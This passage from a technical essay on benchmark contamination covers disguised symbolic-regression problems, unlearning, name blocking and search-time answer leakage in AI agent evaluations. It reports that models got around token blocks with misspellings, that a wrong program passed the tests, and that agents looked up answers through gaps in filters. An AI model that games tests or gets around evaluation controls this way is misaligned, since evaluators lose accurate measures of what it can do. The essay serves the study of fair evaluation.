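Scores are lower on the transformed problems than on the originals. This could be because the disguise prevents models from benefiting from memorization, but it could also be because the transformed formulas are harder.

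Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation by comparing formulas of the same size. Average scores across all their combinations of method and language model were considerably lower on the transformed problems at every level of complexity, including for formulas of at most 15 elements. Longer formulas therefore can't explain the whole gap.

Formulas of the same size can still differ in difficulty. In the oscillator example, the formula for ω is one element shorter than the original but takes the square root of a difference. Suppose ω = 1 and ω₀ = 4, so the formula subtracts 16 from 17. If a candidate formula overestimates the 17 by 1%, it predicts √1.17, or about 1.08, which is 8% too high. In the original formula, the same 1% error changes the energy by only 1%. The numeric score requires every test point to be accurate, so a few rows like this can make a nearly correct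 formula fail.

The filter for problems that Llama could solve without data was not applied to the original problems, so if it removed anything, it would also widen the gap.

Running PySR with the same settings on the original and transformed problems would help to separate the effect of harder problems from that of lost recall. PySR doesn't rely on recall, so any drop in its score would have to come from harder problems, and a larger drop for language models would suggest lost recall. Shojaee and colleagues report PySR's score only on the transformed problems, so we don't know whether these are as hard as the originals. PySR with default settings failed to get within 10% on 43% of the transformed problems, so many of them are difficult even for a solver that doesn't use recall.

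InsightSR came within 10% on 97% of the original problems and 80.2% of the transformed ones. Because it combines PySR with a language model, the 17-point difference could come from either cause.

### Adding new terms

The other half of the benchmark, LSR-Synth, changes the formula itself. Shojaee and colleagues had GPT-4o list familiar terms for a scientific problem and invent plausible new ones, then combined some of each. They kept a combination if a numerical solver could solve it, GPT-4o judged it new, and two experts found it plausible. This produced 128 problems in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, though later studies use a version with 129.

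One of the chemistry problems gives the rate at which a concentration A changes:

dA/dt = −kA² + k_z A² / (βA⁴ + 1)

The first term is standard and the second is invented. With k = 0.2, k_z = 0.5, β = 1 and A = 1, the first term is −0.2 and the second is 0.25, so the concentration rises at a rate of 0.05. A model that recalled only the textbook term would predict that the concentration falls. The model can't recall the complete formula, at least until it trains on the benchmark paper, whose appendix contains the equations.

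A new formula can consist of familiar parts. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a fixed list of 10 to 60 candidate terms for each problem from powers, products and common functions such as sines and exponentials. A simple search that added up to five of these terms to a starting formula solved 77.7% of the problems to within 1%, without a language model or a problem description. Terms proposed by a language model solved 49.8%, and adding them to the fixed list made almost no difference. LSR-Synth protects against recall of whole formulas, but a high score doesn't show that a model contributed any scientific knowledge.

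Yao and colleagues also replaced the variable names with symbols such as x₁ and removed the scientific context. The score from the language model's terms fell by 8.7 points to 41.1%. Since these formulas were designed to be new, the drop probably came more from losing useful background knowledge than from losing memorized answers.

This weakens a claim in *LLM-ACES* (2026), which hid the names in a set of well-known differential equations and took the worse results that followed as evidence of recall. It also treated 31 exact recoveries among 120 Feynman problems as a sign of recall, although a program without a language model can recover some of those formulas.

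### Recalling the textbook formula and rearranging it

LSR-Transform keeps the physical context and the meaning of every variable. Given an oscillator's energy, amplitude and frequencies and asked to find its mass, a model could recall the textbook formula for energy and solve it for m. Shojaee and colleagues note that many of the rearranged formulas have practical uses, such as finding the mass an oscillator needs to store a given amount of energy, so some of them may already be familiar.

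Their test suggests models rarely managed this in 2025. They gave three models the descriptions without the data and took five formulas from each. GPT-4o-mini did best, with the right form on 8 of the 111 transformed problems (7.2%). But all three models were weak by current standards, and a model that has memorized the original formula can still make a mistake in the algebra.

Several 2026 papers are more sceptical of the disguise. *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cautions that transformed equations "can preserve recognizable algebraic motifs". Both *From Score to Diagnosis* (2026) and *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) leave out LSR-Transform and test only on LSR-Synth because of possible memorization. None of these papers appears to have measured how much recall contributes.

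*L2G-SR* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that use the same Llama 3.1 8B model. For four of these methods, the table shows the percentage of problems solved to within 1%, ignoring the worst 5% of predictions.

| Method | LSR-Transform | Materials | Chemistry | Biology | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 34.2 | 24.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| LLM-SR | 34.2 | 60.0 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
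| A-SR | 40.5 | 84.0 | 31.9 | 50.0 | 27.3 |
| L2G-SR | 43.5 | 100.0 | 85.1 | 68.1 | 89.4 |

Better search made a large difference on the four LSR-Synth subjects. On LSR-Transform, direct prompting solved a third of the problems, LLM-SR's search added none, and the best method added only nine points. One would expect this if the model could recall and rearrange some of the formulas but had trouble discovering the rest.

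The model may have guessed simple products and ratios from the meaning of the variables instead of remembering the formula. The transformed problems may also be harder to search, since the oscillator example has four input variables and LSR-Synth problems have at most three. The 34.2% is hard to reconcile with the test at release, in which the same Llama model, without data, got within 10% on only 1.8% of the problems. The later runs probably allowed more attempts or showed the model some of the data.

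Undoing the disguise has also become easier. Shojaee and colleagues created it with SymPy, and an agent with code execution can use the same library to rearrange a formula it remembers. It can then check the result against the data, and a near-zero error would confirm that it had recalled the right formula. Nobody appears to have repeated the test without data on one of the strongest 2026 models. If such a model could write most of the 111 formulas from their descriptions alone, changing the target variable would no longer protect the benchmark from recall.

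## Why a disguise that keeps the structure leaves the known solution usable

If a disguise is reversible and leaves the scores unchanged, every solution to the original problem has a counterpart that scores equally well on the disguised one. For example, an agent that remembers a formula can rearrange it for a new target variable, and the formula stays exact.

### The translation argument

A task consists of the data D that the solver receives, the set A of solutions that the rules allow, and a score s(a) for each solution a. A disguise replaces these with D′, A′ and s′. It preserves the structure if there is an invertible map φ that turns each original solution into a disguised one with the same score:

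s′(φ(a)) = s(a) for every a in A

A translation is invertible if each disguised solution comes from exactly one original solution. By this definition, a published solution a* gets the same score after translation as before.

The translated solution also keeps its rank. Suppose a* is the best solution to the original task, and let b be any solution to the disguised task. Since φ is invertible, b = φ(a) for some original solution a. Then s′(b) = s(a) ≤ s(a*) = s′(φ(a*)), so no solution to the disguised task scores higher than φ(a*).

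For example, a model might predict that people with an income above 50,000 will repay a loan. If the evaluator replaces income with z = (income − 40,000)/10,000, the rule becomes z > 1. The new rule selects the same people, so it gets the same score.

The translation can be less obvious. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) disguises three classic optimization problems, which are not machine learning tasks. One is the knapsack problem, in which the solver picks the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. In the inverted version, the solver picks the least valuable set that weighs at least the total weight of all the items minus the original limit. The answer is the set of items that the original solution leaves behind.

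Suppose three items have weights 3, 4 and 2 and values 5, 6 and 3, and the weight limit is 5. The best choice in the original problem is the first and third items, which together weigh 5 and are worth 8. The inverted problem requires choosing items with the least total value that weigh at least 9 − 5 = 4, and its solution is the second item alone. Here φ swaps the chosen items for the unchosen ones.

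### Methods that need no translation

A solver that doesn't know φ may be unable to translate a solution, but some solutions work without translation. Think of a method as a program M that takes a table of training and test data and returns predictions. Suppose the disguise changes the table with a function g and renames the predicted categories with a function h. The translated program would undo g, run M and apply h. The method is indifferent to the disguise if

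M(g(D)) = h(M(D)) for every table D

Running such a method directly on the disguised table gives the old predictions under their new names, so the solver never has to work out g. Many standard methods are indifferent to common disguises:

| Method | Disguises that don't affect it | Disguises that do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Renaming, reordering or rescaling columns | Mixing columns, as rotation does |
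| Copying the nearest example's label | Renaming or reordering columns; rotation | Rescaling columns by different factors |
| Ordinary linear regression | Renaming, reordering or rescaling columns; rotation | Taking logarithms |

A disguise that keeps the structure can still change a tree model's results slightly. Some tree programs sample columns at random or break ties by column order, so reordering the columns can affect them. Taking the logarithm of a column keeps its values in order but can move a tree's threshold. If the training values on either side of a split are 1 and 100, a tree typically splits halfway between them, at 50.5. On a logarithmic scale, halfway is 10, so a test value of 30 falls on the other side of the split.

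### A published recipe on a renamed table

Suppose the task in a competition is to predict which gym members will cancel, and the winning solution is public. The solution uses target encoding, which replaces each category with the average label of the training rows in that category. It then trains boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

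An evaluator renames the columns and the file, replaces city names with codes, turns dates into day counts from an unknown start, and shuffles the rows. The evaluator also standardizes each numeric column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

Say that three of four training members in Leeds cancelled, and one of four in York. Target encoding replaces Leeds with 0.75 and York with 0.25. If the disguise calls the cities K3 and K8, their averages are still 0.75 and 0.25, because the averages depend only on which rows share a city. The trees therefore receive the same numbers as before. The other steps vary:

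| Step in the recipe | On the disguised table |
|---|---|
| Load `members.csv` and select `city` and `fee` | Fails until the agent substitutes the new names |
| Replace each city with its cancellation rate | Survives |
| Add each city's average income from a census | Fails, because the codes match no real city |
| Add the weekday on which the member joined | Fails as written, but the day count's remainder after division by 7 restores it |
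| Add the fee divided by the number of visits | Fails, because standardizing moved the zero points |
| Train boosted trees with the published settings | Survives |
| Average five runs with different random seeds | Survives |
| Submit memorized test labels | Fails, because the rows are in a new order |

Some of these failures are more serious for the agent than others. It can correct the names in seconds, but the ratio of fee to visits is harder to recover. Suppose fees have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, and visits have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. One member pays 40 for 4 visits and another pays 20 for 8, so their ratios are 10 and 2.5. After standardizing, both ratios are −1. The trees can still approximate the original ratio from the two columns, so the drop in performance may be small.

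The example also shows why labels are the easiest layer of a public solution to hide and methods the hardest: the layers differ in how much a solver must learn about the disguise before reusing them. Suppose the gym has 1,000 test members, half of whom cancelled. After the shuffle, an agent that remembers the labels in their original order knows only how many members cancelled, and would need about 995 bits to assign the labels correctly. Reusing code written for 12 named columns requires at most 29 bits, enough to pick the right one of the 12! possible column orders, and the contents of the columns supply many of those bits. A method that works the same way despite the disguise requires none. Shuffling protects the labels only while the agent can't match the rows to a public copy, which would supply all the missing bits.

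### Hiding the instance perfectly

Even a disguise that reveals nothing about the original instance can leave a published method usable. One example comes from number theory, not from research on language models.

Dividing successive powers of 5 by 23 gives every remainder from 1 to 22 before any repeats. The discrete logarithm problem is to find the exponent x for which 5ˣ leaves a given remainder h. For h = 8, the answer is x = 6, because 5⁶ = 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8.

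Suppose it is public that 5⁶ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. To disguise the problem of finding the exponent 6, the evaluator picks a random number from 0 to 21, say 9, and multiplies 8 by 5⁹. Since 5⁹ leaves a remainder of 11, and 8 × 11 = 88 leaves a remainder of 19, the disguised problem is to find the exponent of 5 that gives a remainder of 19. The answer is 15, and subtracting 9 recovers the original 6.

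The evaluator was equally likely to pick each of the 22 numbers, so every remainder was equally likely to appear, whatever the original problem. A solver given the 19 therefore learns nothing about the 8 it came from. Mathematicians call a problem random self-reducible if they can turn any instance into random instances whose answers reveal the answer to the original.

A memorized answer for 8 is now useless, but a published algorithm still works. One standard method uses the factors of 22, which are 2 and 11:

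| Step | Original, h = 8 | Disguised, h = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise h to the 11th power: a remainder of 1 means x is even, and 22 means it is odd | 1, so x is even | 22, so x is odd |
| Square h and write the remainder as a power of 2, which is the remainder of 5² | 18, from 2⁶, so x leaves 6 when divided by 11 | 16, from 2⁴, so x leaves 4 when divided by 11 |
| Find the only number from 0 to 21 that fits | 6 | 15 |

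The algorithm takes the same steps in both cases and doesn't use the number 9. The solver can still recognize the type of problem, so it knows which algorithm to use. The type may be harder to recognize in a disguised machine learning task.

### When solvers miss the translation

The proof guarantees that a translation exists, but not that a solver will find it. In psychology experiments, people often failed to use a solution they had just learned because the new problem looked different.

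In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only 8% of students who received the puzzle alone thought of it.

In another experiment, students first memorized three stories. In one, a general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on the roads would destroy any large force. The general sends small groups down many roads so that they arrive together. With a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students (92%) solved the tumour puzzle. Without the hint, only 3 of 15 (20%) did, and two of those three gave incomplete solutions and had not thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the general's story about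 equally well, so poor memory does not explain the difference.

In a further experiment without distracting stories, 43% of students solved the puzzle before the hint, and 76% had solved it by the end. Pedone (2001) summarizes this and later work as about 10% success with no story, 30% with the general's story and a further 50% after a hint. The groups were small, and the story's structure does not exactly match the puzzle's. For instance, the mines threaten the army, whereas the rays threaten the tissue around the tumour.

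Strictly isomorphic problems can also differ greatly in difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves disks between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Psychologists rewrote the puzzle with monsters that pass globes to one another or change the size of the globes they hold. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) cites a 1985 study by Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon in which the hardest version was up to 16 times as difficult as the easiest, the original with disks and pegs.

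Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the differences mainly to working memory. To check whether a size change is legal, a person has to imagine the new size and compare it with another globe. People spent most of their time on a puzzle making no net progress, then finished in a quick run of moves that was almost the same in every version.

Practice on one version doesn't immediately help with another. *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000) reports that people who had learned to pass globes did no better on their first attempt at a size-changing problem, and the benefit was clear only on the third. Better tools can make the problem easier. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people solved a size-changing version in half the time when they could manipulate it directly instead of using pencil and paper. An agent that can write a program to track the globes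 has a similar advantage.

Language models can also fail on a disguised problem even when a simple translation is available. Duchnowski and colleagues tested this with graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two connected points match. They inverted the rule to apply to unconnected points, and also swapped the connected and unconnected pairs, so the same colouring remained correct.

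DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved all of the original problems in a random sample but only 38% of the inverted ones. A well-known method colours the points with the most connections first and gives each the first colour that fits. It solved 98% of the originals, so anyone who swapped the pairs back could use it to solve 98% of the inverted problems.

DeepSeek-R1 named the underlying textbook problem in 69% of the inverted cases across the three problem types, often adding that this one was different, so its difficulty was probably not a failure to recognize the connection. The researchers read 100 of its failed attempts at the various versions and found that 93 had reached the length limit before settling on an answer.

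The model did much better when an everyday story hid the problem, such as one about splitting students into groups that separate friends. Its accuracy on graph colouring fell by only 3 points on average. Duchnowski and colleagues report that it solved such problems by recognizing the textbook version and using known strategies.

### Whether this protects a test from a well-read model

The students had encountered the useful idea in only one story. A language model has usually encountered a standard machine learning method many times in many settings, so it doesn't need to trace a disguised table back to a particular source.

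GPT-3, an early model, needed help with the tumour puzzle even in its original form. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the model proposed placing a radiation source inside the tumour, and found the intended solution only after reading the general's story. In *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025), Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz gave GPT-4 and 199 students two stories and one of two business problems. One story described the solution to the tumour puzzle. The other explained that sailors believe dolphins push people to safety because only those pushed towards land survive to report it.

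The first problem was to supply a factory when neither road nor rail could carry enough alone. The solution is to combine several routes, which GPT-4 did in 1 of 15 runs without a hint and in all 15 with one. In the second problem, a company had judged a training course by the employees who chose to finish it. GPT-4 spotted the error in 14 of 15 runs without a hint, while about 20% of the students did.

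None of GPT-4's responses in those 15 runs mentioned using the dolphin story. The model had probably learned about this error, survivorship bias, from its training data and didn't need the story. A disguise is therefore a weak defence when the solution is a familiar idea with many published examples.

A disguise that keeps the structure may be more effective at hiding ideas from distant fields. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites a test in which language models struggled with analogies between stories when the similarity was not visible on the surface. The closest evidence from machine learning is *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to turn the abstracts of 1,214 conference papers into problem statements that left out the solution, then asked models to solve them. A language model judged over 70% of the best solver's proposals feasible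 and complete, but at most 19% matched the published approach.

The solvers did well when the solution extended familiar methods. For example, two models independently proposed one paper's central idea of moving a known type of memory network into hyperbolic (curved) space. But the solvers missed a way to speed up AI agents borrowed from processor design, where chips start computations that may turn out to be unnecessary. Mishra and colleagues chose papers meant to postdate the models' training, so the 19% doesn't show how often a model would recall a solution it had read. Also, nobody ran the proposed solutions.

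An agent in a competition has another advantage over the students, because its developer can give it a general hint. In the 1980 experiments, a hint helped greatly even though it didn't say which story to use. *When Models Know More Than They Say* describes a technique that asks a model to produce a relevant example before it tackles the problem, which improved results over standard prompts.

The agent can also find the published method by trying methods until one works, without noticing that the problem resembles a known one. If each of 20 standard methods takes half an hour to test, it can test all of them in 10 hours, well within the 24 hours that MLE-bench allows. Because the disguise preserves the scores, methods that don't depend on what it changes will perform as well in these trials as on the original data.

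Trial and error works less well for tricks that are specific to one dataset. A table with 30 numeric columns has 870 possible ratios of one column to another. An agent could test them all, but some would look useful by chance. Removing the column names could therefore hide a useful ratio that the names would have suggested.

### What it costs to break the structure

An evaluator who wants the published method to fail can change the problem itself, but the old reference scores then lose their meaning. Suppose a leaderboard has entries a₁ to aₙ, and a₁ won. The leaderboard remains valid on the disguised task only if every entry would earn its old score there:

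s′(φ(aᵢ)) = s(aᵢ) for every i from 1 to n

If the original leaderboard is still valid for the disguised problem, the winning solution still wins. If that solution no longer works as well, at least the top of the leaderboard is wrong. A disguise that preserves only the order of the entries also leaves the winning solution usable, because it still comes first.

Suppose three known solutions scored 0.90, 0.93 and 0.97, and the best one exploited a pattern in the data. After the evaluator removes the pattern, they score 0.90, 0.93 and 0.93. An agent that scores 0.95 on the changed problem has beaten every known solution, but it would rank second on the old leaderboard.

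The evaluator can partly fix this by rerunning public solutions on the changed data. This works only for entrants who published their code, and their solutions were tuned to the original data. The same people would probably have found different tricks for the changed data, so the rerun scores likely understate how well humans would do.

Human baselines can become misleading even when a disguise provably keeps the same scores attainable, because reaching those scores may take more effort. After a rotation of the columns, for example, a solver who knew how to reverse it could use the old tree-based solution unchanged. The original entrants never had to find the reversal, so their results are a poor standard for an agent that does. Similarly, the time people take to solve the Tower of Hanoi with disks and pegs is a poor guide to how long they would need with monsters and globes.

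Making a known solution hard to find has limited value, because a disguise that obscures the solution for a model that has read it can also make the problem harder for a model that hasn't. The low fidelity of heavily reworded exam questions suggests this. Evaluators can still compare agents with one another on the changed task, but they need new human results to compare agents with people.

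## Removing access to the solution instead of disguising the problem

An evaluator can also leave the problem recognizable and remove the agent's access to the solution. If the agent can neither remember the solution nor look it up, it gains little from knowing which competition it is in. The data and the scoring rule stay the same, so the old leaderboard still applies. The table compares the main ways of removing access with disguising the problem.

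| Approach | What it removes | What it leaves | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise | Cues in the problem | The solution, in memory and online | Any evaluator |
| Filtering the training data | Copies of the solution that the filter catches | Reworded copies that it misses | The model's developer |
| Unlearning | Direct recall | Traces of the solution, and lookups | Anyone with the model's weights |
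| Switching off the network | Lookups | Memory | Any evaluator |
| Using only new problems | Memory of those problems | Memory of similar ones | Anyone who knows when the training data ends |

Retraining a large model without the solution would be cleaner than unlearning, but it is prohibitively expensive.

### Making a model forget an algorithm

Unlearning is extra training that suppresses particular knowledge in a finished model. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used it in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* to test whether models could rediscover 20 standard computer science algorithms. Models have read about these algorithms many times, as they have about well-known winning methods in machine learning, though the tasks in this study are not machine learning tasks.

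They used three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and made a separate copy of each model forget each algorithm. First, they trained the copy on about 3,000 questions about the algorithm, paired with answers such as "I don't know". Then the copy answered 40 to 60 further questions, 16 times each. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave an answer 1 point if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Training made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

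A = (answer's reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers earn the point, each of those gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others gets about −0.6. If none do, the model has nothing to learn from, so the first stage was necessary. The researchers also mixed in ordinary maths and coding examples to preserve other skills. Afterwards, on average, between 90% and 96% of each model's answers to test questions showed no knowledge of the algorithm.

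Each copy then had 128 attempts at programming problems that called for the missing algorithm. An attempt lasted up to 20 rounds, in which the model could run code, submit a solution and read an explanation of any failure. To succeed, a program had to pass every test and take little more time than a reference solution. The researchers also read every accepted program, because tests can miss faults. One program, meant to find the item that fills more than half of a list, passed by checking only 64 positions chosen by a fixed formula. It would fail on a list with too few copies of the item at those positions.

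The table shows the average percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7 | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3 | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, at least one model recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms:

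- six that find routes or connections in networks: breadth-first search, Dijkstra, Bellman–Ford, Floyd–Warshall, Prim and a shortest-path method for networks without loops
- five others: Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, Huffman coding, Gray codes, union-find and Kadane's algorithm

No model recovered the other nine, which were mostly harder. The models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms rated 2 or 3 on a programming site's difficulty scale, and none of the six rated 4 to 7.

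In one successful attempt at Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes from a starting point, Qwen3-4B-Thinking first treated every road as equally long. It then tried Bellman–Ford, which was too slow. In the fourth round it found the algorithm's central idea, which is to repeatedly pick the nearest unprocessed point. Feedback of this kind raised the model's success rate from 20.5% to 30.1% but did not increase the number of algorithms it recovered.

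### What the models lost besides the algorithm

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning may be incomplete, so they treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on a model's ability to reinvent. Dijkstra's algorithm illustrates the problem, since it had the lowest forgetting rate in all three models, and Gemma-4-12B solved 88% of the problems after unlearning, compared with 52% before. The unlearning training used questions about the algorithms, not programming problems, so a model may still have known how to write an algorithm it had stopped describing. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) similarly argues that blocking particular questions, answers or keywords may not stop a model from recalling what it memorized when a question is reworded.

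The upper limit holds only if unlearning left the model's other skills intact. Gemma-4-12B's average score over the 20 algorithms fell from 71.8% to 65.8% on a coding test and from 82.2% to 68.0% on a maths test. After it unlearned one of the algorithms, the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, its maths score was 45.6%. The two Qwen models lost less, and one of them improved slightly at coding.

General tests can also miss damage to closely related skills. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) defines collateral forgetting as a loss that would not have occurred if the model had been retrained without the unwanted material. It proves that this loss is concentrated near that material in two simple kinds of model. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern in language models: their answers deteriorated most on examples similar to the forgotten ones. *PreUnlearn* (2026) criticizes the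 usual practice of reporting overall scores because they hide how the damage spreads.

The step-by-step hints allow a more specific check of what unlearning removed. A model given the full recipe doesn't have to invent anything, so if it does much worse than before unlearning, it has lost more than the idea. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded with the recipe before and after unlearning for the nine unrecovered algorithms.

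| Algorithm | Purpose | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyer–Moore majority vote | Find the item that fills over half of a list | 100 → 100 | 86 → 88 |
| Inverse Burrows–Wheeler | Restore text rearranged for compression | 96 → 100 | 58 → 48 |
| Pollard's rho | Find a factor of a large number | 63 → 75 | 91 → 69 |
| Strassen | Multiply matrices quickly | 38 → 25 | 63 → 88 |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Find a phrase in a text | 100 → 56 | 94 → 86 |
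| Hungarian | Assign workers to jobs at the lowest cost | 2 → 24 | 79 → 17 |
| Manacher | Find the longest palindrome | 99 → 31 | 94 → 16 |
| Hierholzer | Find a route that uses every link once | 50 → 5 | 71 → 13 |
| Stoer–Wagner | Find the cheapest way to split a network | 76 → 23 | 93 → 6 |

Majority vote is the clearest case of a missing idea, since both models could still carry it out but never thought of it. On the last three algorithms, they did far worse even when given the recipe, so their failure without hints is only weak evidence that they couldn't have invented those algorithms.

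The training may have caused some of this directly. The judge's instructions for Dijkstra's algorithm were to give no point for any correct account of the method, even one presented as a new derivation. A model trained this way might learn to avoid the right idea as well as forget it.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that current models have limited ability to make foundational innovations. That conclusion is too broad to draw from these problems and models of this size. The strongest models of 2026 are much more capable than the ones tested, and outside evaluators usually can't retrain them.

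Deciding what information about a Kaggle competition to remove from a model would also be difficult. Removing the fact that translating comments helped in the Jigsaw challenge might impair the model's knowledge of other ways to create extra training data, and a fair test should preserve that knowledge.

### Blocking only the name

Zhao and colleagues also tried a milder intervention that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and they set the scores of tokens that begin an algorithm's name to minus infinity so that the model could never write them. Models got around the first blocks by misspelling the names, for example as "Dijsktra" and then "DJikstra", so the researchers repeated the blocking up to three times. For Dijkstra's algorithm, they blocked 42 tokens in total in Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

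| Model | Success before | Success after | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 57.9% | −22.8 | −28% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 48.9% | −31.4 | −39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.8% | 75.9% | −17.9 | −19% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.6% | 77.8% | −20.8 | −21% |

The 19% to 39% drop that the researchers highlight is relative. In absolute terms, the models lost 18 to 31 percentage points. Both smaller models fell to zero on Stoer–Wagner and Pollard's rho. When the name Stoer–Wagner was blocked, Qwen3-4B-Thinking submitted a simpler method that gives the wrong answer. It described and wrote Dijkstra's algorithm correctly without naming it.

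The researchers take this as evidence that the name is a retrieval cue. But the blocked tokens for Dijkstra's algorithm also included the single letters `d` and `f`, which programmers often use as variable names, so blocking them may have caused some of the loss by making code awkward to write. The two larger models' maths scores hardly changed and their coding scores fell by 3 to 5 points, so general damage probably doesn't explain most of their loss.

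This may be another reason why removing names from a problem's description achieves so little. The programming problems didn't name the algorithms. The models supplied the names themselves, and stopping them from doing so made a large difference. An agent that reads an anonymous competition description can likewise write the competition's name in its own notes and continue from there.

### Answers found during the test

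Unlearning and name blocking don't stop an agent from looking up the solution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied lookups on six sets of public medical questions, which are not machine learning tasks. They distinguish three levels:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include a site that hosts the benchmark or similar exam questions. The researchers detect this by matching web addresses against a list.
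- **Question-context leakage:** a page the agent opens contains the question or its source passage, but not the answer. They measure the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question, as a fraction of the question's length.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** the page contains both the question and its answer. A language model judges this, and human checks on two of the benchmarks confirmed at least 94% of the cases it flagged.

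They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches they could inspect. It found explicit answers for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) in MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, but for only 1% to 8% of questions in the other five sets. On MedMCQA, its accuracy was 19% just before it found an explicit answer and 79% on the next turn. The first figure is low partly because turns without an answer counted as wrong.

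Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest increase on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark. This appears to be the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions without metadata leakage. The comparison assumes that questions with and without leakage are equally hard. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. On MedMCQA, excluding all questions with leaked answers lowers the score from about 87% to 85%.

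A high leakage rate doesn't necessarily inflate scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a medical licensing benchmark. It already scored 97% without search, so search could raise its score only slightly, to 99%.

### Why rewording is a weak defence against search

Older search engines match words, so rewording a problem can hide it from them. "Detect toxic comments" and "identify abusive messages" have no words in common. Newer ones also search by meaning. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, describe how such systems turn each query and document into a list of numbers, or vector, and compare the vectors. A common measure is the cosine similarity:

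similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the original description has the vector (4, 3) and the reworded one has (3, 4), their similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. An unrelated page with the vector (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 to the reworded description, so the original still ranks far above that page.

Rewording has some effect. Li and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms still caused problems for most of the systems they tested, and that paraphrasing harmed short queries most. In *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026), a legal search system placed the right passage in its top ten for 79% of reworded queries, compared with 98% when the stored passages were reworded the same way. The rewording left some key words unchanged, so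 a more thorough disguise might work better. In *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026), three styles of rewording changed the ranking score of a meaning-based system by −12%, −10% and +3%.

An agent can also try several queries or search for a telltale column name. The closest test of a disguise against such an agent comes from *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents update software documentation. An earlier version masked each project's identity but allowed internet access, and 31% of runs still retrieved the original change that contained the answer. *DoGBench* does not report a rate without masking, so it is unclear how much the disguise helped. The benchmark now blocks all network access except to the models.

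A disguise can make lookups harder to detect. Two of Wang and colleagues' three checks search the pages an agent opens for the question's wording. If the evaluator has reworded the question, those checks will miss the public original unless the evaluator runs them with the original wording.

### Switching off the network or filtering it

Blocking the network also removes legitimate help. With search, Tongyi Deep Research's score on MedMCQA rose from 72% to 87%, and leaked answers seem to account for only a small part of the gain. A machine learning agent may similarly need software documentation or a pretrained model.

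Some evaluators therefore block only the pages that contain solutions. *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce published results, blocks the site that hosts the original code. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents millions of unlabeled examples to classify or extract information from, and internet access through a filter that blocked the public labels and models trained on them. Agents occasionally reach answers through gaps in such filters, so the researchers had a language model audit all 60 runs and reran the one it judged contaminated.

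The need for isolation varies with the task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) let coding agents use the web and checked by hand whether they looked up solutions. It found no cases of this, and under 1% of the agents' tool calls went to the web.

### No internet and only new competitions

The simplest way to block both lookup and recall is to switch off the internet and use only competitions that began after the model's training data ended. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) did this with ten open models and four Kaggle competitions on tabular data. The latest training cutoff among the models was 25 June 2025, and the earliest competition opened in late October 2025. The test labels stayed outside the agents' workspace. Each model completed five successful runs at each of three time limits: 4, 10 and 20 minutes per attempt. Running the full set cost around $10.

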